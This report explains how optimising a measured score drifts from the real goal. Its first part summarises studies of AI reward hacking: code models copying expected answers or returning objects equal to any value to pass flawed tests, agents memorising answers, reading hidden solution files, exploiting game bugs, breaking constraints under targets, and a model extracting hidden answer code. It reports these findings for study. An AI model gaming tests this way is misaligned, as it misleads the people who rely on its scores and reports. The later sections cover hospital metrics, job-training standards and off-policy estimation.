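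The hacking also carried over to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests for each problem in HumanEval, a standard set, and hid the rest. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that hacked them rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Here the models usually copied expected answers into their programs instead of rewriting the test. These figures are less certain than those for the puzzles, because another language model decided what counted as a hack, and its agreement with human judges was only moderate to substantial.

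In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked both readings on CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. They trained mainly Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, on about 3,200 problems. The reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete test suite with three known flaws. For example, a program could pass any test that compares its output with the right answer by returning an object that counts as equal to every value. The model saw only the problem statements, so it had to discover the flaws by itself. They measured G with a complete test suite, which they did not use in training.

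The pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 0.86. On the complete tests it rose to 0.49 near step 100 of training and then fell to 0.12, the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found with reward models. Beigi and colleagues count a program as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. The hack rate ended near 0.65, but it stayed above 0.25 only from about step 164. Between the peak and that step, more and more programs passed the flawed tests but only some of the complete ones. A monitor that flagged only blatant hacks would have missed roughly the first 60 steps of the decline.

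To test whether the reward caused the hacking, Beigi and colleagues copied the model at about step 180, when its hack rate was 0.40, and continued training the copies with different rewards. With the complete tests as the reward, the hack rate fell to 0.06 within 20 steps and later to 0.03. With random rewards, it ended between 0.04 and 0.07. When they repaired two of the three flaws, 85% to 91% of the remaining hacks used the third. Because all the copies started from the same model, the rewards explain these differences. The experiment is some of the clearest available evidence that optimisation causes drift.

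Training on the complete tests did not erase what the model had learned about hacking. After 80 steps on those tests, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy back to the flawed tests, and its hack rate passed 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. They also found a way to predict later hacking. They showed saved versions of the model a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Among versions that hacked less than 5% of the time, those that often gave good answers had a hack rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those that rarely did. The researchers tested this forecast in only one kind of environment, with flaws they knew about in advance.

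### Searching for a better score without retraining

Optimisation can also act on an agent's work without changing the model. In an "autoresearch" loop, an unsupervised coding agent repeatedly edits a program, runs a scoring script, and keeps the edit if the score improves. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, ran such a loop on a task from their own product, which checks people's recitation of the Quran from memory. The program receives an automatic transcript of a recording and must identify the verses recited and split the transcript between them, or reject the recording if it isn't a recitation. The score adds up three kinds of error, so lower is better, and a program that rejects everything scores 2.0.

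Askarbekuly and colleagues gave Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) three runs each, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. In the first study, the agents optimised the score on the same 258 recordings that produced the final result, and the error reports printed the correct verse numbers. In the second, they gave the agents 151 recordings to optimise on and kept 107 for a final test that the agents never saw. They also told the agents about the hidden test, removed the correct answers from the error reports, and isolated each run from the others.

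| Average over three runs | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study: score | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| First study: verse numbers written into each program | 0 | 19 to 41 |
| Second study: score on visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study: score on hidden recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Second study: hidden score without rejection errors | 0.121 | 0.085 |

All six programs in the first study used much the same general method. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments and refused to add special cases for single recordings. Codex continued, and much of its tenfold lead came from memorised answers. One of its programs mapped a garbled transcript directly to the correct verse. Without a hidden test, the first study could not measure G directly, so its evidence of gaming comes from the contents of the programs. The count of verse numbers is a crude measure because it would include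 legitimate constants such as chapter boundaries.

The memorised answers disappeared in the second study, but Askarbekuly and colleagues had changed four things at once, so they can't tell which was responsible. Codex's score still worsened by 0.231 between the visible and hidden recordings, compared with 0.052 for Claude. Most of that difference came from a Codex program accepting one recording that wasn't a recitation. The hidden set contained only two such recordings, so this mistake added 0.5 to that run's score. Without rejection errors, Codex's average gap is about 0.065, only slightly larger than Claude's.

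On the rest of the task, Codex's programs did better than Claude's on the hidden recordings. Codex had optimised the visible score well past the point where it was much of a guide to quality, but this did no harm. The result resembles the earlier example of choosing the best of a thousand support agents by a noisy score. Askarbekuly and colleagues call the agents' behaviour in the first study "generalizing" and "metric-maximizing", but warn that twelve programs for one task do not establish a lasting trait of either agent.

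The best program scored 0.079 on the hidden recordings, against 0.760 for the company's hand-built system, and has since replaced it. But the team used the hidden scores to choose that program, so they are no longer a fully independent measure of its quality. The team also discarded two early runs, one by Claude because the test file was visible to it, and one by Codex because it had read earlier logs and another agent's unfinished solution through a shared code history.

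### Finished agents that meet a flaw or a target

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measured how often finished models take a shortcut when one is available. The researchers adapted 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship, and gave each agent access to simulated files. In single-player games, the files contained the solution and, for some games, source code with an exploitable bug. In two-player games, the agent could find its opponent's instructions, or a file whose contents the opponent would read at every turn. Because the researchers had planted the shortcuts, software could detect when an agent used one, without a human or a language model as judge.

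Twelve models played each game in five sequences of three rounds, and a sequence counted as hacked if the agent used a shortcut in any round. Hack rates averaged 17.2% and ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. On average, agents exploited the bugs in 34.8% of sequences but tried to edit the opponent's input in only 3.8%. A model's low rate on one shortcut was a poor predictor of its rates on the others. For example, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of sequences.

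Separate experiments with five of the models examined what changes these rates. Most models hacked more on harder versions of a game, perhaps because a shortcut is more useful when an honest win is unlikely. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced but did not eliminate them. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost had little effect, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less. When models kept their memory across ten games of Wordle, those that hacked once almost always hacked again.

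These rates describe how readily a model exploits a flaw, but they do not measure drift, because nobody trained the models on the results of these games. Some of the recorded hacks may be innocent. The standard instructions told agents to follow the rules of the game but didn't forbid them to read files, and an agent may open one while exploring. A weak model might trigger a bug by accident, for example by placing a large disk on a smaller one in the Tower of Hanoi. Roth and colleagues argue that many hacks were deliberate, citing their repetition and cases where a model acknowledged the rules in its written reasoning and then broke them.

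*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether agents break ethical, legal or safety constraints to meet a key performance indicator (KPI). Each scenario has a "mandated" version, which directly requires the agent to achieve the KPI outcome, and an "incentivized" version, which only applies KPI pressure. Violation rates across twelve models ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most were at least 25%. Some models later rated their own actions as unethical, so failure to recognize the constraints does not explain every violation.

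Comparing the two versions helps distinguish obeying a bad order from choosing a bad method. But both versions include a target, so the comparison does not show how often the same agents would break the same constraints without one, and that baseline is needed to attribute the violations to the target. A target does not always lead to violations, since results varied widely between models and at least one model committed none.

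### Benchmarks that misjudge the work

A score can also be wrong before anyone optimises it. SWE-bench Verified gives agents 500 real problems from open-source software projects and uses automated tests to decide whether each patch solves its problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of these projects whether they would accept 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch.

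Maintainers can disagree about a patch for reasons of taste, so METR set a baseline using 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores on the automated tests were still 24.2 percentage points higher on average than their acceptance rates. Using the unadjusted gap of 34.9 points would mean blaming the agents for about ten points that human-written patches would also have lost.

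METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistent reviews. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, and others because they broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem. However, the agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults and does not claim that the agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches.

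This finding shows that the score is a poor measure, but it is only weak evidence of drift. A gap that widened from one model to the next would suggest drift. The adjusted acceptance rate did rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Even a clear trend would not establish the cause, though developers do have a reason to raise the score because they routinely report it when announcing new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark because of increasing contamination, meaning that its problems or solutions had entered training data (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

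Cheating can make even a single model's score hard to interpret. METR also estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts such attempts:

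| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each row is based on a different assumption about what the model would have done if it had been unable to cheat. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would have failed every time, which may underrate a model that took a shortcut on a task it could have solved. Counting it as success assumes the model would have succeeded every time. Leaving out the cheating attempts assumes the remaining tasks are representative, but this removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's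 ability. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it believes GPT-5.6 Sol is not far ahead of other leading models.

The result shows how much a flawed score can mislead, but it does not establish what caused the cheating. METR tested finished versions of the model, not a series from different points in training, and it believes the wording of tasks and prompts also affects how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication because METR had received confidential information, but METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

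Scores can also be too low. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined logs from 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer, and the agent has to query a database, make changes and follow the airline's policy. The usual score, pass^5, estimates how often an agent would succeed on all five attempts at a task. The researchers looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially ones where stronger models did relatively badly. Language models then judged from the logs whether the grading was correct, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

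A search for errors in a benchmark found them in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the policy given to the agent. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that agents reliably passed only about 1.6% of the flawed tasks. If the benchmark's owners had repaired these tasks between two model releases, the newer model would have appeared much better even if it was not. Because the search began with tasks that agents failed, it was more likely to find scores that were too low than ones that were too high.

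Kirgis and colleagues collected examples of inflated scores from other benchmarks. Agents had found the answers in online blogs, copied fixes from a later version of the code, and altered the evaluation program to report success. Kirgis and colleagues also list other scores that were too low, including one case where a bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks. All of these are measurement faults, and they would count as drift only if optimisation made them more common.

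Correct grading would still miss another weakness found in the logs. In 13 of the 25 sound airline tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy. Kirgis and colleagues counted how often the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline comparing only the scores would have little reason to prefer either model, but GPT-4 Turbo would probably cost it far more once customers learned to insist.

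## Does subtracting what would have happened anyway repair the measure?

In the earlier support-desk example, 80% of the agent's tickets stayed closed, but 62% would have stayed closed without it. The company could reward the agent for the difference of 18 percentage points instead of the 80, so the agent no longer gets credit for problems customers would have solved themselves. Whether this improves the agent's behaviour depends on how the company turns the difference into a reward and how much control the agent has over which tickets it handles.

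Wang, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics*, study this problem with a principal–agent model, in which a principal sets a reward and an agent acts to maximize it. In their main example, the principal is a health regulator and the agent is a hospital that chooses which patients to treat.

### Three rewards for the same hospital

The regulator first announces how it will calculate the reward. The hospital then looks at each patient's characteristics and decides whether to treat. It knows the average outcome with and without treatment for every kind of patient. The regulator sees the characteristics of all patients, but outcomes only for those the hospital treats. The model ignores the cost of treatment and assumes the recorded outcome is what the regulator cares about, so the only thing that can go wrong is which patients the hospital chooses to treat.

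The benefit of a treatment policy is the total improvement in outcomes compared with treating nobody. Regret is how far this falls short of the best policy open to the hospital. If Y is a treated patient's outcome and B is the regulator's estimate of that patient's outcome without treatment, the three rewards are:

- average treated outcome: the average of Y over treated patients
- average effect on the treated: the average of Y − B over treated patients
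- total treatment effect: the sum of Y − B over treated patients

Suppose the hospital has 300 patients in three equal groups, and B is correct for each group.

| Group of 100 | Survive if treated | Survive if untreated | Lives saved by treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 98 | 97 | 1 |
| Moderate | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Severe | 60 | 20 | 40 |

Under the first reward, the hospital treats only the mild group and scores 98%, because treating anyone else would lower its average. It saves 1 life out of a possible 61, so its regret is 60. A hospital that used to treat everyone would raise its score from 83% to 98% by switching to this policy, and 60 more patients would die. Under the second reward, the hospital treats only the severe group, which gives an average effect of 40 points, compared with about 20 for treating everyone. It saves 40 lives, so its regret is 21. Under the third, every group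 adds to the total, so the hospital treats all three and saves 61 lives.

Wang and colleagues prove general versions of these results. Regret under the average treated outcome has no upper limit, because the hospital may treat people whom treatment harms. If 99 of the mild patients would have survived without treatment, the hospital would still treat the mild patients, and one more of them would die. With survival as the outcome, the loss can't exceed the number of patients, but other outcomes may have no such limit. Under the average effect on the treated, the hospital never treats a group that treatment harms, so regret is at most the total benefit available. Under the total treatment effect, regret is zero, even if the hospital has room for only some of its patients.

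The third reward differs from the first in two ways, both necessary. If the regulator paid for the total number of treated survivors without subtracting anything, the hospital would treat everyone with a chance of survival, including people who would do better untreated.

### Surgery report cards

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these two states with those in the rest of the country between 1987 and 1994.

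A fall in deaths after bypass surgery could mean better surgery or healthier patients. To separate the two, Dranove and colleagues also followed everyone who entered hospital with a heart attack. Many of these patients are candidates for a bypass, but a heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little control over who arrives. The researchers judged how ill each patient was by hospital costs and days in hospital during the previous year.

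By these measures, bypass patients in the two states became 3.7% to 5.3% less ill relative to those elsewhere, while heart-attack patients did not. The chance of a bypass within a year of a heart attack rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, on a base of 13.1%, and the whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Among those who had, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points more than among healthier patients, on a base of 9.4%. Dranove and colleagues also cite a survey in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards.

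Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998) had earlier studied New York and concluded that report cards greatly improved care. Dranove and colleagues roughly reproduced this result when they looked only at bypass patients, whose one-year death rate fell by about 1 percentage point. They attribute the fall to the selection of healthier patients. If they are right, the published measure improved while many of the patients it was meant to protect got worse care.

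The evidence that sicker patients were harmed is stronger than the evidence that patients were harmed overall. When Dranove and colleagues allowed for a separate time trend in the two states, the average half-point rise in heart-failure readmissions disappeared, but the gap between sicker and healthier patients stayed at 2.3 points. The increase in deaths among sicker patients was statistically significant in only one of their two main analyses. They also found a benefit, since more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, and they limit their conclusions to the short run.

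Both states had adjusted the death rates for patients' recorded risks, which should have reduced the incentive to avoid sick people. Dranove and colleagues give several reasons why the incentive might remain. Surgeons know things about patients that aren't in the records, weaker hospitals can hide their weakness by treating easy cases, and a few unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation. Risk adjustment also uses a different baseline from the total treatment effect, since it compares a hospital's results with those expected for similar patients who had the operation, not with what would have happened without it. A hospital's adjusted death rate therefore doesn't rise when it turns away a patient it could have saved.

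### Job-training programmes

A randomised experiment in job training tests this more directly, because it measured what happened to people without the programme. Under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), more than 600 local centres trained disadvantaged Americans. Centres earned bonuses for meeting standards for their trainees' employment and wages, measured when trainees left or 13 weeks later. These bonuses could reach 20% to 30% of a centre's budget. At 16 centres, researchers randomly assigned accepted applicants either to have access to the programme or to be barred from it for 18 months.

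Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, sorted the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and training centre. For each group, they calculated four performance measures like those in the standards and used the experiment to estimate how much the programme had raised earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months. If the standards were a good guide to the programme's effects, groups with high scores should also have shown large effects.

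The performance measures mostly did not track the training's effects. Of the 32 relationships Heckman and colleagues estimated for men and women, 20 were negative, including 15 of the 16 for women. No measure explained more than 12.5% of the variation in effects between groups. The strongest relationship was negative: groups of women with higher wages at the end of training had gained less employment over 18 months. It was the only one significant at the 5% level, and one or two out of 32 would reach that level by chance. The results are therefore better evidence that the standards were uninformative than that they were perverse. The estimated effects for small groups are also noisy, which would partly hide any real relationship. However, a later chapter by Heckman, Heinrich and Smith analyses the same experiment under two different sets of assumptions and reaches the same conclusion with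 both.

One possible explanation is that training encourages some people to study further, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later. Training can also do harm that an outcome standard would miss. Heckman and Smith (2000), in *The Sensitivity of Experimental Impact Estimates*, report that training in the experiment lowered the earnings of male youths over 18 months. A centre that trained these youths could have met an employment standard while lowering their earnings.

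Critics of the standards worried mainly about creaming (or cream skimming), which means choosing people who will score well instead of those who will gain most. Heckman and colleagues found some signs of it but estimated that it reduced earnings gains only slightly, because the programme's effects varied little with people's prospects. Among women, the estimated gain was zero for the lowest-earning fifth and roughly constant from there up to the top tenth. This estimate assumes training did not change how the women ranked by earnings. Creaming does far more damage when, as in the hospital example, the people with the worst prospects have the most to gain.

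Staff did not always respond to the incentive, either. Caseworkers in Corpus Christi, Texas, favoured applicants with low expected earnings, even though this hurt the centre's score. The bonuses went to the centre's budget, not to the caseworkers, who seem to have cared about helping the neediest. The hospital model does not include such motives.

Programmes seldom reward centres for their effects, though this would be an obvious reform. Heckman and colleagues explain that estimating effects takes years, costs more than counting jobs, and invites disputes about methods, while managers need quick feedback. The total effect might also be too narrow a goal. The law told centres to serve people who "can benefit from, and are most in need of" training, but the people who can benefit may not be those most in need. Barnow and Smith therefore describe an ideal system as one that rewards both effects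 on earnings and service to people who are hard to help.

### When the agent knows more than the evaluator

The guarantee of zero regret requires the hospital and the regulator to see the same patient characteristics. Suppose 200 patients look identical in the regulator's records, but doctors can tell that 100 are frail and 100 are sturdy. Of the frail patients, 30 would survive with treatment and 10 without. Of the sturdy patients, 85 would survive with treatment and 90 without. The regulator's baseline of 50% survival without treatment is correct for the 200 patients as a whole.

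Under the total treatment effect, treating the frail group would give the hospital a score of 30 − 50 = −20, so it turns them away. The sturdy group gives it 85 − 50 = 35, so it treats them. The regulator records 35 lives saved, but treatment has caused 5 deaths and the hospital has passed up the chance to save 20 lives, so its regret is 25 lives.

Wang and colleagues show that regret per patient is at most 2γ, where γ is the average gap between the regulator's baseline and the one the hospital could calculate from everything it knows. They also show that regret can come arbitrarily close to γ. In the example, γ is 40 percentage points and regret is 12.5 points per patient, well below the limit of 80. The limit is small only when the unrecorded characteristics have little effect on how patients would do without treatment.

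It seems natural to give the regulator more information, but this can make matters worse. Consider four groups of 100 patients, where the regulator can learn a patient's age but never their frailty:

| Group of 100 | Survive if treated | Survive if untreated | Decision with one baseline (60) | Decision with baselines by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and sturdy | 95 | 90 | Treat | Treat (baseline 80) |
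| Young and frail | 78 | 70 | Treat | Refuse (baseline 80) |
| Old and sturdy | 55 | 60 | Refuse | Treat (baseline 40) |
| Old and frail | 15 | 20 | Refuse | Refuse (baseline 40) |

The hospital treats a group whenever its survival with treatment is above the baseline. With one baseline for everyone, it happens to treat exactly the two groups that benefit, and it saves 13 lives. With separate baselines by age, it turns away the young frail patients and treats the old sturdy ones, whom treatment harms. The net number of lives saved falls to zero, even though the baselines are more accurate, with γ falling from 20 points to 15. A more accurate baseline helps only if it leads the hospital to make better treatment decisions.

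Wang and colleagues found the same effect in medical data. They used records of 300 horses with colic, some of which had surgery, and a trial of 7,264 stroke patients that compared heparin plus aspirin with aspirin alone. They fitted a statistical model to each dataset, treated its predictions as the truth, and calculated how an agent would respond to each reward. The table shows the average gain per case compared with treating nobody. Each dataset uses a different outcome scale.

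| Reward | Horses | Stroke patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average treated outcome | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Average effect on the treated | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| Total effect, evaluator sees all features | 0.148 | 0.025 |
| Total effect, evaluator sees no features | 0.100 | −0.049 |
| Total effect, evaluator sees only demographic features | 0.100 | −0.064 |

For the stroke patients, a baseline that used demographic features gave a worse result than a single baseline for all patients. Both were worse than rewarding the average treated outcome with no baseline. That reward did little harm because it led the agent to treat almost nobody, whereas the single baseline led it to treat 48% of patients, when the model predicted that heparin would help only 19%. For the horses, a single baseline captured about two thirds of the possible gain. When Wang and colleagues gave the evaluator the stroke patients' most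 informative features first, regret fell substantially with fewer than half of the 20 features. These simulations assume an agent that responds perfectly, so they illustrate the danger but do not measure how often it occurs in real hospitals.

In all these examples, the baseline was correct on average for the patients it covered. If the baseline is too high, the hospital refuses every group whose true benefit is smaller than the error. In the first example, if the baseline were 25 points too high, the hospital would refuse the moderate group, and 20 more patients would die. It would still treat the severe group, which gains 40 points from treatment. If the baseline is too low, the hospital treats groups that treatment harms by less than the error.

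A regulator could estimate the baseline from untreated patients in clinical trials or other records. These patients must include every kind that the hospital sees, and they must fare as well without treatment as similar patients would at the hospital. The hospital's own untreated patients are a riskier source. In the frailty example, everyone the hospital turned away was frail, so a baseline from them would be 10% instead of 50%, and the hospital's score for treating the sturdy patients would rise from 35 lives to 75. Also, if the reward works as intended, the hospital treats everyone in a group that benefits, which leaves no untreated patients in that group for comparison. Requiring the hospital to leave some untreated would supply the data, but Wang and colleagues point out that this may be unethical.

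### Ranking hospitals with different patients

Regulators often publish rankings as well, and the total treatment effect is a poor basis for ranking hospitals because it grows with the number of patients. A second hospital might have 300 patients in each of the three original groups and save 1, 15 and 30 lives per hundred through treatment. Its total would be 138 lives, compared with 61 for the first hospital, although no patient would do better there and most would do worse.

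Dividing by the number of patients, treated or not, corrects for a hospital's size but not for its mix of patients. The first hospital then scores 20.3 lives per hundred patients and the second 15.3. But a third hospital that is just as good as the first, with 80% of its patients in the mild group and 10% in each of the others, would score only 6.8. Wang and colleagues also correct for the mix by weighting each patient so that every hospital's caseload resembles the same reference population. If that population has a third of its patients in each group, the first and third hospitals both score 20.3.

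They prove that such weights do not distort a hospital's choices if it can treat as many patients as it likes. The weights can distort its choices when capacity is limited. Suppose the first hospital can treat only 100 people and the reference population is 60% moderate, 20% mild and 20% severe. Each moderate patient then counts three times as much as a severe one. Treating 100 moderate patients saves 20 lives and scores 3 × 20 = 60, while treating 100 severe patients saves 40 lives and scores 40. The hospital therefore fills its beds with moderate patients to get the higher score, even though it would save more lives by treating severe ones.

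The ranking also assumes that patients fare the same whichever hospital turns them away. If one hospital is better with mild cases and another with severe ones, the choice of reference population can determine which ranks higher. Wang and colleagues want regulators to make that choice openly, since any score favours some patients over others.

### When agents reveal better metrics

The agent often knows things that the evaluator's records lack, so the evaluator could ask it what to measure. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) examines when an agent would reveal this. In its model, a client offers a price for a job, and a contractor accepts if the price covers the cost. The client knows how costs vary in general but not the cost of a particular job. Before the client sets prices, the contractor decides whether to reveal a metric related to cost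 that the client has never thought of. The contractor can't lie about the metric or reveal it only for selected jobs.

Suppose each job is worth $95 to the client and costs the contractor $20, $40, $70 or $80, with equal probability. Without the metric, the client does best by offering $40. The contractor accepts half the jobs and makes an average profit of $5 per job offered.

If the metric separates the two expensive kinds of job from the two cheap ones, the client offers $80 for the expensive jobs and still pays $40 for the others. The contractor's average profit rises to $7.50 and the client's rises from $27.50 to $35, so the contractor reveals the metric. If the metric instead identifies only the $20 jobs, the client pays $20 for those and $40 for the rest. The contractor's profit falls to zero, so it keeps the metric secret.

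Wang and colleagues prove more generally that agents prefer to reveal metrics that strongly distinguish the hardest tasks from the rest, and to conceal those that strongly distinguish the easiest. For example, a university would tell a government funder how many low-income students it enrols, but not how much it expects in private donations. Similarly, a regulator that relied on hospitals' suggestions would probably hear a lot about what makes patients difficult to treat and little about what makes them easy to treat. This is an inference, since the model concerns payment for costs rather than credit for outcomes, but the hospital with frail and sturdy patients would have the same reason to conceal frailty. If it disclosed frailty, the regulator would use the correct baseline for each group, and the hospital's best possible score would fall from 35 lives to 20.

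The contractor can also reveal the metric with random noise added, a middle option between silence and full disclosure. The client can then adjust its prices somewhat, but not precisely enough to take all the contractor's profit on cheap jobs. Wang and colleagues show that under fairly broad conditions the contractor prefers this to both alternatives, and that it can leave the client better off than silence would.

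## What can logged choice probabilities reveal about the actions not taken?

A regulator who wants to pay hospitals for the lives they save needs to know how similar patients fare without treatment, but can't observe this if a hospital treats everyone who would benefit. A software agent that makes some of its choices at random avoids this problem because it sometimes takes actions it would usually reject. If the agent also logs the probability of each choice, an analyst can use those cases to estimate how a different policy would have performed, without having to deploy it.

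### Reweighting the log

Each row of the log needs four things:

- the context x, meaning whatever the agent knew when it chose
- the action a that it took
- the propensity p, the probability with which it chose that action
- the outcomes, ideally both M and an independent measure of G

Suppose the support agent either writes a full answer or closes the ticket at once with a link to a help page. For each ticket, it picks at random, choosing the answer with probability 0.8 and the link with probability 0.2.

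| Action | Propensity | Tickets | Stayed closed | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.8 | 800 | 480 (60%) | 440 (55%) |
| Link and closure | 0.2 | 200 | 160 (80%) | 60 (30%) |
| All tickets | | 1,000 | 640 (64%) | 500 (50%) |

The company wonders what would happen if the agent always sent the link. Only one ticket in five got the link, so each of those tickets has to stand for five. The 160 that stayed closed become 800 out of 1,000, or 80%, and the 60 solved problems become 300, or 30%. This is the inverse-propensity estimator. In general, the estimated value of a new policy π is

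V(π) = (1/n) × Σ wᵢYᵢ, with wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ

where n is the number of rows, Yᵢ is the outcome in row i, and π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the new policy would take the logged action in that context. A policy that sends the link half the time gives weights of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 to the link tickets and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 to the others. Its estimates are 70% closed and 42.5% solved.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the logging equals the true value. In a given context, the log contains action a with probability p(a), and the weight multiplies its outcome by π(a)/p(a). On average, the action therefore contributes p(a) × π(a)/p(a) × (average outcome of a). The p(a) cancels, leaving π(a) times the average outcome, which is what the action would contribute on average under the new policy.

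The cancellation works only if p(a) is above zero wherever π(a) is (the overlap condition), the propensities are correct, and each ticket's outcome depends only on what the agent did with that ticket.

The link policy would widen the gap between M and G from 14 points to 50. The company can predict this only because it recorded whether each problem was solved. If it had logged only closures, it would favor the link with some confidence based on the same calculation, since the predicted 80% would be accurate.

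### Less noisy versions

The estimate of 80% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, partly because the number of links varies by chance. If the agent had sent 220 links and 176 of those tickets had stayed closed, the success rate would still be 80%, but the estimate would be 176 × 5 / 1,000 = 88%. The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rows. That gives (176 × 5) / (220 × 5) = 80%, and the standard error falls to about 3 points. This estimator is slightly biased, but the bias shrinks as the log grows.

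A doubly robust estimator adds a model that predicts the outcome of each action. It takes the average prediction for the new policy and then corrects it with the weighted prediction errors in the log:

V(π) = average prediction under π + (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × (Yᵢ − predicted Yᵢ)

Say the model predicts that 70% of link tickets will stay closed. With 220 links and a true rate of 80%, the correction is 220 × 5 × 0.1 / 1,000 = 11 points, so the estimate is 81% instead of 88%. The weights now multiply only the prediction errors, which are smaller than the outcomes if the model is reasonably accurate.

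The estimator is called doubly robust because only the propensities or the model needs to be correct. Correct propensities remove the bias of a poor model, and a correct model makes the correction average zero even if the propensities are wrong. If both are wrong, the estimate can be biased.

Measuring G usually costs more than measuring M, so the company might phone only one customer in ten. An analyst can treat the phone call as a second random choice with a known probability. A link ticket with a phone answer then has a weight of 1 / (0.2 × 0.1) = 50. About 20 such tickets remain, and the standard error of the self-normalised estimate for solved problems rises from 3 to 10 percentage points. The fall from 50% to 30% would still show up, though not very clearly.

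### Reserve prices at Bing

Bottou and colleagues checked this kind of estimate against measurements on a large system, the Bing ad engine. It shows an ad above the search results, in the "mainline", only if the ad's score reaches a minimum called the reserve. The researchers wanted to know how different reserves would change the number of ads, the clicks and the revenue.

For five weeks, they multiplied the mainline reserves by a random number on each page view in one slice of traffic. The multipliers averaged 1, and 95% of them fell between 0.52 and 1.74. The log covered 22 million result pages. To estimate the effect of lower reserves, they weighted each page by how likely its multiplier was under a distribution with a lower average, divided by how likely it was under the distribution they had used.

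A second slice of the same size ran over the same weeks with reserves about 18% lower, and the ads, clicks and revenue measured there closely matched the estimates. The randomised pages had slightly more mainline ads than a third slice that ran without randomisation, but clicks and revenue did not differ significantly. The estimates became very uncertain for reserves outside the range tested in the experiment.

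Bottou and colleagues widened that range by choosing better weights. Users click on ads without seeing the engine's internal scores, and many different multipliers produce the same page. The weights could therefore compare the probabilities of the displayed ads instead of those of the multipliers. This works if the change can affect the outcome only through the quantity used for the weights. The support company could likewise use the probability of sending a link instead of that of the reply's exact words, provided that the new policy doesn't change how links and answers are worded.

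In a second experiment with 12 million pages, they used the log to tune the engine. They maximised an estimate of the ads' value to advertisers rather than revenue, which can grow through higher prices without any improvement in the ads. They also capped the average number of mainline ads to avoid annoying users. The log made this possible because it recorded several outcomes for the same random choices.

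All these estimates assume that neither users nor advertisers react to the change. Bottou and colleagues randomized by page rather than by user, so one person would see a mixture of reserves. If people gradually learn to ignore a site with too many poor ads, such a log won't show it.

### Too few examples of the alternative

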